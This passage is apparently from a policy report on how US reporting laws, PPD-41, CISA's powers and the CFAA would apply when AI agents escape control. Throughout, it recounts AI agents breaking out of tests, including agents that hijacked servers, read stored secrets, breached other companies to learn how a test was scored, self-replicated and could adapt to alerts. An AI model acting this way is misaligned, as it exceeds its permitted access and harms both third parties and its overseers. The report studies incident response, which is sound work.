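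CIRCIA applies to organisations in critical infrastructure sectors. Information technology is one of these sectors, but AI is not. The rule proposed in 2024 would generally cover any organisation in a listed sector that is too big to count as a small business, as well as smaller ones that meet sector-specific criteria, such as selling IT services to the federal government. A large AI developer would probably be covered because of its size alone. CISA has since said it is considering comments asking for clearer definitions and lighter duties, so the final rule could be narrower.

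It is harder to say whether a breakout would count, because the proposal defines a substantial incident mostly by what happens to the reporting organisation's own systems, such as a substantial loss of data or service, or a disruption of its business. In OpenAI's case, the agents took over an internal server, disabled it and later read hundreds of stored secrets, so OpenAI might have had to report as the victim of its own agents. It could try to use CIRCIA's exception for good-faith actions that a system's owner has specifically requested, such as a security test, but OpenAI had asked its agents to attack a test target, not its own server.

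By contrast, the proposal would probably not have required Anthropic to report its agents' break-ins, because none of the published details describe serious harm to Anthropic's own systems. Any duty to report would have fallen on the organisations the agents broke into, and the first three had not noticed. A breakout will go unreported if only the victim has to report it and only the developer has the evidence.

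One advantage of CIRCIA over the state laws is that CISA must make the reports it receives available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, whereas a state office can keep a report indefinitely without sharing it.

### The 2015 information-sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA, is meant to make voluntary sharing less risky. It does not require anyone to report. It protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" with the government or one another. An indicator might be the address of a server that agents use to send commands.

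A defensive measure is an action, technique or tool that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat to a computer system. The definition excludes anything that destroys, disables or substantially harms another party's system, or gives unauthorised access to it, unless that party has consented. Hugging Face could therefore share a filter that blocks the agents' traffic. But the act's legal protections would not have applied if it had broken into another company's machine to delete a copy of an agent.

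An attack can probably qualify as a threat under the act even if no human directed it, because the act defines a threat by its possible effects on a system. It is less clear whether the act protects a developer that shares records of its model's training or reasoning, because those records may not identify a particular attack, even if they help explain why an agent escaped.

The act's future is also uncertain. Congress gave it a ten-year term, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it that November and has since extended it for short periods, one of which ran until September 30, 2026. A company that wants the act's protection in an emergency first has to check that it is still in force.

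### From a state office to a federal agency

If a developer reports a breakout to Cal OES, the office must review the report but has no duty to notify any federal agency. If it chooses to notify one, it must work out which. California's and Illinois's laws refer only to "the federal government", and New York's to "other governmental entities". An official could reasonably pick the FBI because there has been an intrusion, CISA because victims need help, or CAISI because the source is an AI model.

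One reason to give states this discretion is that a report might describe an unfixed flaw in a developer's defences, and each additional recipient could leak it. That argument is weaker when the system is still spreading. Arnold and Llerena argue that leaving reports in a state agency with limited authority imposes the burden of reporting for little of the benefit, since states often lack the resources and expertise for national security matters. Requiring states to forward reports of ongoing incidents, while letting them decide whether to forward others, would address most of both concerns.

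Employees can sometimes report an incident that their developer does not. California's whistleblower law, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the reporting law does. Its definition covers foundation models of any size and includes theft of model weights that causes property damage, even if nobody is hurt. California may forward employees' reports to the federal government. The earlier text of the Illinois bill would also protect employees who report directly to a federal authority.

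### Should more incidents be reportable?

Arnold and Llerena argue for a wider reporting duty mainly because developers know far more about their systems than the government does and may prefer not to disclose their failures. Relying on voluntary disclosure also puts companies that are open about their mistakes under more scrutiny than those that say nothing. The current thresholds make this worse because the government will already know about any incident that has killed 50 people or caused $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena would at least require reports of model theft and loss of control before any harm occurs.

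A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would help incident reports reach federal responders. According to the forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer and loss of control of a model.

OpenAI also wants a wider duty, although it did not support SB 53 until after the governor had signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August the company asked the state to cover models still in training or evaluation. The request concerns conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it might not cover a system that copied itself onto cloud machines it had rented normally, because the system would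 not have breached anyone's security.

The first objections are cost and duplication, which companies have also raised against CIRCIA. An AI developer could have to send separate reports about the same event to three states and CISA, and the people writing them may be the same people trying to stop the system.

Badly designed reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to do a weaker one or none at all. Companies could avoid looking for incidents for the same reason. Anthropic found its first three break-ins because it chose to review its old test runs, and a company that feared the consequences might not have done so.

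If developers had to report every minor out-of-scope action, officials might also struggle to find the few reports that needed an urgent response. The UK's AI Security Institute saw 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 test runs.

These are good arguments against requiring a full report on everything, but much weaker ones against requiring a short notice of a serious incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies file a simple notice first where a fuller report would interfere with the response, then provide the details once the incident is over or when officials ask. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. For a system that is still running, the notice would need to identify the model, the machines it is known to be on and someone at the developer who can shut it down. States do not specifically ask for any of these on their reporting forms. Illinois comes closest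 to requiring the shutdown contact, because the earlier text of its bill would make large developers keep three named contacts on file with the state.

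## Who takes the lead among federal agencies

Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama issued in July 2016, divides the response to a serious cyber incident among federal agencies. It makes the FBI responsible for pursuing the source, CISA for helping the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) for intelligence, with none of them in command of the others. The directive is older than today's AI agents, but its terms are broad enough to cover most cases in which an agent breaks into other people's computers.

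### How the directive divides the work

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, networks, the information on them, or the infrastructure they control. It requires the first federal agency that learns of an incident to quickly notify the other relevant agencies. This could partly offset the weakness in the state reporting laws. If Cal OES forwarded a report only to the FBI, the FBI would have to tell CISA, provided the event counted as a cyber incident.

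Agencies then work on three things at once:

- Threat response means investigating the incident, working out who or what is behind it, finding other victims and looking for ways to disrupt the source. The Justice Department leads this through the FBI.
- Asset response means helping victims protect their systems, fix weaknesses and recover. The Department of Homeland Security leads this, now through CISA.
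- Intelligence support means building a picture of the threat and sharing it with the responders. ODNI leads this.

These three kinds of work apply to any cyber incident, but PPD-41 names lead agencies only for "significant" ones. The government normally leaves recovery to the affected business, so Hugging Face acted in line with federal policy when it removed OpenAI's agents from its systems itself.

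### What makes an incident significant

An incident is significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Officials can count a group of related incidents as one, which would be important if an AI agent were spreading through many small companies without doing much damage to any of them.

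Agencies rate incidents from Level 0 to Level 5. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft plan for carrying out the directive, treats Level 3 and above as significant. The table combines the draft plan's rules with the level descriptions in CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*.

| Level | Expected harm to safety, security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties | Federal coordination in the 2024 draft |
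|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (Baseline, Low) | Unlikely | Agencies use their normal procedures |
| 2 (Medium) | Possible | Some of the plan's arrangements may apply |
| 3 (High) | Likely to be demonstrable | The incident is significant, and the full arrangements typically apply |
| 4 (Severe) | Likely to be significant | Same as Level 3 |
| 5 (Emergency) | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure, the stability of the government or people's lives | Same as Level 3 |

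Under the draft, senior officials agree on the rating in a White House committee called the Cyber Response Group, and the National Security Council (NSC) decides if they cannot. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) criticises PPD-41 for providing no standard method of rating incidents, which leaves officials to improvise each time. Five years later, CISA's draft listed a national scoring process among the things agencies still needed to develop.

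A runaway AI would be especially hard to rate because the rating depends on an attack's intended consequences as well as the attacker's observed actions. The agents in the Hugging Face breach attacked a real company to understand how a test was scored, an apparently harmless aim. The known damage would probably put the breach below Level 3, though an official could reasonably have argued for a higher rating while the agents were still active. An agent's level of access and whether it is spreading seem like better grounds for a rating than its goal, which may be a poor guide to the harm it will do.

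### The Cyber Unified Coordination Group

For a significant incident, agencies coordinate through a temporary body called a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (Cyber UCG). The Cyber Response Group can create one, and so can the NSC committees made up of cabinet members or their deputies. One is also formed when any two agencies that usually attend the Cyber Response Group request it. A Cyber UCG is mandatory if the incident affects an infrastructure operator on Homeland Security's list of those whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

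The three lead agencies normally form the core of the group. It also includes the agencies responsible for any affected sector, such as the Department of Energy for electricity or the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals. The group can bring in private companies too, so an AI developer could take part in the response to its own agent.

The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lists the Commerce Department and NSA among the usual members of the Cyber Response Group. Commerce, which houses CAISSI, could therefore join one other agency in requesting a Cyber UCG. But the directive gives CAISSI no fixed place in the response.

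A Cyber UCG plans the response, shares information among its members and coordinates what they tell the public. It cannot give its members orders. PPD-41 leaves each agency's legal powers and chain of command unchanged, and agencies keep control of their own staff and equipment unless their heads agree otherwise. The group takes disputes it cannot settle to the Cyber Response Group, which can pass them to more senior NSC committees and ultimately to the president.

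### Are the directive and the plan still current?

PPD-41 appears to be in force. Before the Trump administration published its cybersecurity strategy in March 2026, PYMNTS relayed a Nextgov/FCW report that officials planned to review the directive and might revise it. Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026) described the strategy as a high-level document that left specific policies to a later implementation plan. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* rescinded two older directives on the security of classified and military systems, but not PPD-41. There is no public sign of an order revoking or replacing PPD-41, although presidents can keep such orders secret.

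The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which explains how agencies should apply PPD-41, was first published in 2016. CISA meant to finish an update by the end of 2024, but that December it released only a draft, on which it took comments until February 14, 2025. CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* page still offered the update only as a draft in August 2025, and CISA does not appear to have issued a final version since.

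The draft lists work that would remain even after it is final, including procedures for setting up and running a Cyber UCG, training for the people involved, and tools for them to communicate during an incident. Obama had already asked in his 2016 annex for the group's operating procedures to be written within 180 days.

PPD-41 does not mention AI, and the 2024 draft does not seem to either, though CISA published it two years after the release of ChatGPT. Responders would have to fit a runaway AI into rules written with human attackers in mind.

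### Does a runaway AI count as a cyber incident?

An attack can count as a cyber incident without a human attacker, because the definition depends on what happens to computers and information. The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the official copy of PPD-41, opens by listing malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity as dangers to the country's networks. The Hugging Face breach was clearly a cyber incident because the agents took over servers and copied private code, and it would have been one even if nobody had worked out where the agents came from.

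It is less clear whether the directive covers an agent that replicates without a break-in, for example by renting cloud servers and copying itself onto them. If the agent copies its developer's secret weights, it jeopardises the confidentiality of the developer's information, which should be enough to count as a cyber incident. An open-weight model has no secret weights to expose, so if its copies have not attacked anyone or disrupted any service, there may be no cyber incident, even though the system is spreading and nobody controls it.

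Officials could overcome this obstacle by arguing that the copies "imminently" threaten other computers. Under the directive, a cyber incident can also include a weakness in a system or its internal controls that a "threat source" could exploit, and the directive does not say that the source must be a person. An agency that wanted to act early could therefore find a basis for coordinating with others, though it could also decide that no incident had occurred if it preferred to leave the problem to someone else.

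### Who leads before there is visible damage?

At Levels 0 to 2, an incident is not yet significant and PPD-41 names no lead agency. The FBI would still normally investigate an intrusion, and CISA would offer help to the victims. A suspicious event at a developer might not fit either role well. For example, OpenAI's June 27 alert about its agents' message board involved no known outside victim for CISA to help and no obvious criminal for the FBI to pursue.

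The decision to call an incident significant could also come late, because it depends on the likely harm, which only the developer may have the information to judge.

### When the source is a cooperating US company

If the developer has identified its agent and wants to help, the most useful federal action may be a phone call to make sure the developer stops every running copy. PPD-41 does not specify who should make that call. Threat response includes finding a way to disrupt the source, which suggests that the FBI should call in a significant incident. But CISA already works with AI companies on cyber defence through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and NSA and CAISI take reports of control incidents. Without a Cyber UCG, a company could get calls from all four agencies while it is still trying to stop its agent.

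The FBI and CISA each have advantages as the agency that contacts the company. The FBI can look for other victims and get evidence through the courts, but a company may be reluctant to speak freely to it if employees may have broken the law. CISA is less threatening to the company but has less power to make it answer. A sensible division would have CISA handle urgent technical questions and the FBI preserve evidence, with both seeing the same information.

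PPD-41 also directs responders to generally let an affected company decide when to notify other companies and the public. This makes sense for a company that is only a victim. A developer whose agents damage its own systems and then attack someone else is also the source of the incident, and it may have reasons to delay telling people. Anthropic waited nine days to tell Philadelphia police about the false tip. The directive allows the government to issue its own public statement if a significant federal interest is at stake, and responders should be ready to use that exception when a developer's silence leaves others exposed.

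### If power, hospitals or other services fail

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan covers only what happens to computers and networks. If a runaway agent cut off a city's electricity, other officials would handle the effects on people and buildings under the National Response Framework, the government's general guide to disasters. Agencies would set up a second coordination group for the physical emergency, and Obama's annex directs the Cyber UCG to form a combined group with it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also publishes *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (2023) for local emergency managers.

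Under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law, the president can declare an emergency, usually after a governor asks, and FEMA can then provide money and practical help such as generators, shelter and staff. The act defines an emergency as almost any occasion when a state needs federal help to protect lives or property, so a blackout caused by an AI agent could qualify. A "major disaster" declaration, which opens up more aid, would be harder to justify because the event would have to count as a natural catastrophe unless the agent had caused a fire, flood or explosion.

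If an AI agent causes a blackout, FEMA can supply hospitals with emergency power, but the Stafford Act gives it no way to find or shut down the agent. An agent that is still active might also attack systems that the relief effort needs.

### The new AI security roles

Executive Order 14409 and its companion memorandum, NSPM-11, did not change the PPD-41 arrangement or put any agency in charge of responding to an AI incident. According to Horizon, the order directs Treasury, NSA and CISA to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. NSA's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can choose to share models with the government before releasing them. If one of these models later escaped, NSA might already know what it could do. NSA would be less likely to know about a model still in development, like the research model in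 the Hugging Face breach.

Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws would mostly help defenders block an agent's next break-in. It will work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm flaws and decide which patches to release first. CISA is responsible for speeding up cyber defence across civilian agencies and helping others get defensive tools.

Under NSPM-11, NSA's AI Security Center is to work with willing companies to secure their data centres and run joint exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The government's personnel office is also to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts. The reserve could be valuable in a breakout, when agencies might suddenly need more people who understand AI agents.

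### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other officials: Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

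The group's first task is to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. The report would be due in 120 days, around February 1, 2027. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group will also review how agencies find out about AI breaches, hacks and system failures, and recommend how the government could respond better, including under its existing powers. According to Hindustan Times, the group's reported charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to report such incidents. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are reportedly members too.

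The task force works on policy. Its announced job is "coordinating" the federal effort on AI, and no public description gives it the power to run the response to a live incident or command other agencies' staff. Its recommendations could change who leads such a response in future. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the task force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

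Clayton has already gone somewhat further in practice. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said in an October 17 interview that "we immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations patch their systems and prevent a recurrence. He did not cite a legal power to require this. A large developer with a lot to lose would probably comply anyway, but an uncooperative company or an unknown person running an open-weight model might not.

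Clayton said that incident reporting was a central priority and that the task force was considering making it mandatory. He has an official role in responding to a serious cyber incident because ODNI leads intelligence support under PPD-41, but he is not in charge of the FBI's investigation or CISA's work with victims.

### Vacancies and changes at the White House

A coordinated response needs people in the coordinating jobs, and several of these jobs changed hands in November 2026. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the president's main adviser on cybersecurity, lost his job after a series of technology outages. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that replacing him was among the first tasks of the new White House chief of staff, Stephen Miller. The same article says Trump's nominee to run CISA was one of several nominees facing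 obstacles in the Senate.

It is not clear who took over from Cairncross as national cyber director. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* names Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (November 25, 2026) reports that Clayton is filling in and Davies is the nominee for the permanent post. This matters because the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the national cyber director before making a declaration that can release money from a special cyber response fund.

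The White House also told Townhall that it would reorganise cyber policy through the NSC and the Homeland Security Council. It said CISA planned to hire 200 "mission-critical" staff and at least 400 others. CISA had earlier lost about a third of its workforce. The new staff should help but will need time to learn the job.

### Should one agency be in charge?

*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by Andrew Faulhaber of CSIS, argues that no agency is currently in charge. Faulhaber points out that CISA is the national coordinator in a major cyberattack but has no clear power to direct other agencies. He wants a lead agency, such as CISA, to have more authority, and a permanent operations centre where CISA, the FBI, the military, intelligence agencies and others can work in the same room. He expects a large AI-driven attack to disrupt the digital communications that separate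 offices would need.

The main argument for dividing the lead by function is that it has worked before. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a widely used network-management program. That December, the FBI, CISA and ODNI formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, with each taking the role that PPD-41 assigns it. The FBI investigated, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software, and ODNI coordinated intelligence. By early January 2021, they had found that about 18,000 customers were affected, but that the intruders had gone further into the systems of a much smaller number, including fewer than ten federal agencies.

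The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the response in January 2022. Agencies told it that a central forum had improved coordination but that sharing information with one another was often slow and difficult.

The SolarWinds response is good evidence that the three agencies can investigate and clean up a large intrusion together, but much weaker evidence that they could stop one in progress. The intruders had been inside some networks for months before a private security company noticed them, so a response that took days or weeks was still useful. In Palisade's demonstration, by contrast, an AI agent copied itself to three more machines in under three hours.

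An operations centre would speed up the response without requiring new legal powers. The case for giving one agency command over the others is weaker. The FBI, CISA and the military work under different laws, and putting CISA in charge would not let it use the FBI's power to obtain warrants or the military's weapons. It also would not give anyone more control over the private computers where an escaped system would probably be running. A president could fix a more immediate problem without waiting for Congress by naming one official in advance to call the developer and bring the agencies together.

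## What CISA and Homeland Security can and cannot do

CISA can order a civilian federal agency to disconnect a computer that an AI agent has taken over, but it cannot order a private company to do so. It can offer a company help, send it warnings and, in narrow circumstances, find out who owns a vulnerable machine. These powers suit CISA's role under PPD-41, which is to help victims, but they are poorly suited to stopping a runaway system because most of the computers that could run one are privately owned.

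| Power | Statute | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Binding operational directives | 44 U.S.C. 3553(b)(2) | Civilian federal agencies |
| Emergency directives | 44 U.S.C. 3553(h) | Civilian federal agencies |
| Threat hunting on federal networks | 44 U.S.C. 3553(b)(7) | Civilian federal agencies |
| Help for victims | 6 U.S.C. 659(c)(6) and (f) | Nobody |
| Subpoenas to identify owners | 6 U.S.C. 659(p) | Companies that hold the owner's customer records, such as internet providers |
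| Alerts and other warnings | 6 U.S.C. 659(c) | Nobody |

The Secretary of Homeland Security formally holds the powers over agencies, and CISA's director carries them out under a separate statute.

### Orders to federal agencies

A binding operational directive is "a compulsory direction to an agency", in the statutory definition that Counsel Stack reproduces. CISA often uses these directives to set continuing security requirements. In June 2026, for example, acting director Nick Andersen described a forthcoming directive that would have agencies concentrate on the riskiest software flaws instead of applying every patch as fast as they can, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). This change might make agencies harder for an AI agent to break into.

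CISA can issue an emergency directive when an attack is already under way. The law, in govinfo's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, lets the Secretary direct the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" with a computer system if there is a known or reasonably suspected threat that is substantial to that agency's information security. The text does not require a human attacker. CISA used an emergency directive in 2020 to make agencies disconnect SolarWinds Orion, and it could use one to make an agency disconnect a server running a copy of an AI model.

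CISA's directives also cover systems that contractors run for an agency. Suppose an AI agent gets into a company's server that stores an agency's benefit records. CISA can direct the agency, but not the company, to deal with it. The agency can then press the company to take the server offline, presumably through its contract. If the agent's model is running on another of the company's machines that does no work for the government, the directive does not cover that machine.

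If a threat is imminent and the Secretary expects an agency to take too long to carry out a directive, the Secretary can authorise the use of CISA's own intrusion detection and prevention tools on the agency's systems. The Secretary must make this decision personally and notify each affected agency first. These tools could block an AI agent's traffic to the agency, but the AI agent would keep running on its private server.

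None of these powers covers national security systems, or the military and intelligence systems whose loss would be most damaging.

### Searching federal networks

Since 2021, Congress has allowed CISA to hunt for threats on civilian agencies' systems without notifying the agencies first or getting their permission. This power would be valuable against a runaway AI agent because the affected agency may not know that anything is wrong. The first three organisations that Anthropic's agents broke into did not know.

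If CISA's threat hunters found an AI agent on an agency's network, they might be able to trace its commands to a private server, but they could not search that server without its owner's consent.

### Help for companies that ask

CISA has teams that can help a private victim find an intruder, remove it and restore services. These teams work "upon request", according to govinfo's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*. CISA can turn a request down, and the victim cannot challenge the decision.

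When Congress set up this arrangement in 2014, it specified that the law did not require private companies to ask for help or to follow CISA's recommendations. It included a similar rule when it expanded CISA's powers in 2021. A company could therefore call CISA, learn that one of its servers is running a copy of a runaway system, and lawfully leave the server on.

There are good reasons for keeping this help voluntary. A hospital knows better than CISA which of its computers keep patients alive, and companies might stop calling if a call could end in an order to shut down. These reasons are weaker when the agent is spreading, because a company that leaves its server running avoids the disruption while the copies attack other people.

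The Transportation Security Administration, also part of Homeland Security, is one exception. It can issue security directives to pipelines, railways and airlines, and it imposed cybersecurity duties on pipeline companies after the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack of 2021. It has no such power over AI developers or ordinary data centres.

### Subpoenas to find an owner

CISA sometimes finds a vulnerable machine on the internet but cannot tell who owns it. Since 2021, it has been able to subpoena the owner's details from a company that has them. The machine must have a specific security flaw and be of a type commonly used for work related to critical infrastructure. Home computers and phones do not qualify.

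According to CISA's *Subpoena Process*, the agency can demand only a name, an address, the length and type of service, and a telephone number, network address or similar identifier. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems. CISA has to coordinate each subpoena with the Justice Department, which would also have to enforce it in court.

CISA's subpoena power depends on whether a machine has a security flaw, regardless of what is running on it. If an agent broke into a power company's server through a known flaw, CISA could use a subpoena to identify the company and warn it. If the agent instead rented an ordinary cloud server with stolen money, there might be no flaw to justify a subpoena, even if CISA knew exactly what the server was doing.

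CISA then has up to seven days to notify the owner. The notice must make clear that responding is voluntary, and CISA's *Responding to Notice of a Subpoena* tells owners that the agency encourages them to fix the problem "but does not require them to do so". CISA also generally needs the owner's consent to identify them to the FBI for an investigation, unless another agency has already named them in connection with a suspected incident.

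Once the CIRCIA rule takes effect, CISA will be able to subpoena covered organisations that it believes have failed to report an incident. This will give CISA another way to get information, but it still won't be able to make anyone disconnect a machine.

### Alerts and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA can at any time publish an alert that describes the files an agent leaves behind, the flaws it exploits and the addresses from which it receives commands. This may be CISA's best tool when copies are scattered across victims' machines, because an alert can reach owners whom CISA has not identified, and their cloud providers can act on it too. But somebody has to find the agent before CISA has anything to describe, and an agent with internet access could read the alert and change its behaviour.

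CISA can share more sensitive details privately through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it set up in 2021 to plan and exchange information with companies and other governments. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025), which drew on two tabletop exercises, explains how developers, providers and users of AI systems can voluntarily tell CISA about attacks and vulnerabilities. CISA analyses what they send and can pass it to other agencies, companies and foreign partners, within limits that the sender sets. The playbook relies partly on the legal protections of the 2015 information-sharing act.

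The playbook mainly covers attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model's training data or feeding it inputs designed to mislead it. A developer could use the same channel to report that its own agent had broken into another company, since the victim has suffered an ordinary intrusion. But the playbook has no procedure for a system that its developer cannot stop. CISA did not endorse a definition of a control incident, in which the AI is the source of the danger, until 21 months after the playbook.

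The collaborative also depends on companies wanting to work with CISA. In February 2026, CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported that the agency's coordination with industry had worsened, and that some organisations had turned to consultants and industry alliances for help. CISA had effectively closed a division that worked with businesses, states and foreign governments.

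### Does CISA have enough people?

Many of CyberScoop's sources were anonymous, and some saw bright spots, but CISA's management had already admitted to a staff shortage. In a November 2025 memo, Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, wrote that staff losses had "limited CISA's ability to fully support national security imperatives". IT Brew's *CISA to prioritize new hires in 2026* (2025) reports the memo's estimate that about 40% of posts in key mission areas were vacant.

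Members of CISA's red teams were among the roughly one-third of its workforce that left, according to *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026). Red teams simulate attacks to find weaknesses before real attackers do. CISA would badly need people with that experience in a breakout, because the agents that escaped in 2026 were mostly doing the same kind of work.

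A government shutdown can make the shortage much worse. Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown* reported that 60% of CISA's staff were on furlough in March 2026. Andersen said the agency was largely limited to responding to imminent threats. It could presumably still have responded to a runaway agent that somebody reported, but it would have been less likely to find one itself.

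CISA is now hiring, with an initial target of 329 new staff. In June 2026, Andersen expected to make about 180 tentative offers by the end of the month. By September 9, at least 250 people had tentative offers but were still waiting for final steps such as security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*.

Andersen has been acting director since February 2026, and his predecessor was also acting. An acting director can generally use the same legal powers as a permanent one, so the vacancy should not stop CISA from issuing an emergency directive. It may matter more for long-term planning and for CISA's influence when agencies disagree about who should do what.

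It is hard to tell whether the shortage affected the response to the 2026 breakouts, because no public account describes what CISA did.

### The CISA 2030 strategy

On October 26, 2026, CISA published a strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, in which it promises to "deprioritize threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", according to MeriTalk. An all-hazards approach prepares for a disruption whatever its cause, such as a storm, a software fault or a foreign hacker. CISA plans instead to use intelligence about threats to guide its work, and to concentrate on infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage to public safety, the economy or national security.

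CISA's two main reasons for the change are more capable attackers and limited resources. In a foreword quoted by Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Andersen writes that "nation-state actors and other malicious adversaries" are growing more sophisticated and that even a strong defence may not keep them all out. He wants CISA to be ready to find intruders quickly and evict them. He also said in September that the government could not protect every system equally, which is hard to dispute, particularly for an agency that has lost so many people.

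A runaway AI fits this plan poorly because it may have no adversary behind it. Intelligence agencies watch foreign governments and criminal groups, so they would be unlikely to warn CISA that an American company's test agents had escaped. The advantage of an all-hazards approach is that nobody has to predict who or what will cause an incident.

CISA's focus on consequences is more helpful. If an agent threatened a city's electricity, CISA would have reason to treat it as a priority whoever was responsible, and much of the work of removing an intruder is the same for an AI agent as for a human. This focus is less useful at the beginning of an incident, when copies might run on a university's servers or at a small company that rents out graphics processors. Neither is likely to be near the top of a list of critical infrastructure, but those copies could be the easiest to remove because there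 would be only a few of them.

Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* reports that, under the strategy, CISA will lead national efforts to secure new technologies, including "superintelligence". ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) adds that the strategy covers the use of AI in defence and threats that AI makes possible. Andersen has described AI security as securing models, using AI to defend networks, and making sure organisations understand AI's governance and data risks. His list does not include containing an escaped agent, although securing models could include preventing an escape.

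The strategy does not identify which services will get fewer resources, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which draws on reporting by Nextgov. CISA has until December 25, 2026 to begin reviewing its core services and until late April 2027 to produce a plan for carrying out the strategy. The review could determine whether a university or small cloud company that finds an AI agent on its servers can still expect CISA to send a team.

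## Whether computer crime law covers an intrusion no person intended

Federal computer crime law probably does not cover an AI agent that breaks into a company during a test if nobody intended it to. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, applies to people and organisations, and its main offences require intent to access a computer without permission or to damage it. The Act clearly covers someone who releases an agent to attack others. Lawyers disagree about whether a prosecutor could win a case against a developer that has seen its agents break out before and runs the test again.

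This affects the response to an incident as well as any later punishment. When a victim reports an unknown intruder, as Hugging Face did, the FBI can investigate because a crime is the most likely explanation. Once agents learn that the intruder was an AI that nobody had told to attack, they may struggle to get a search warrant, because they must show a judge probable cause that someone committed a crime.

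### What the offences require

Four offences in the CFAA (18 U.S.C. § 1030) matter most here. The table is based on the text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* and gives the usual maximum sentence for a first offence.

| Offence | Act | Mental state | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information | Intends the access | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
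| (a)(5)(A) | Transmitting a program, code or command that damages a protected computer | Knows of the transmission and intends the damage | 10 years if it causes a listed harm, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization and damaging it | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage | 5 years if it causes a listed harm, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization and causing damage and loss | Intends the access, with no mental state required for the harm | 1 year |

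The listed harms are at least $5,000 of loss within a year, interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to certain government computers, and damage to ten or more protected computers within a year. The maximum sentence under (a)(5)(A) rises to life imprisonment if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death.

Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In (a)(5)(B) it applies only to the damage, so a prosecutor still has to prove that the defendant intended to access the computer. Testing agents recklessly does not by itself mean that a company intended to access anyone's system. Only (a)(5)(A) does not require access, but it requires that the defendant intended to cause damage.

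In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to the stricter "intentionally" in (a)(2). According to a Senate report, Congress wanted to punish deliberate intrusions but not mistaken or careless ones. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that, under the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

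### Access, damage and loss

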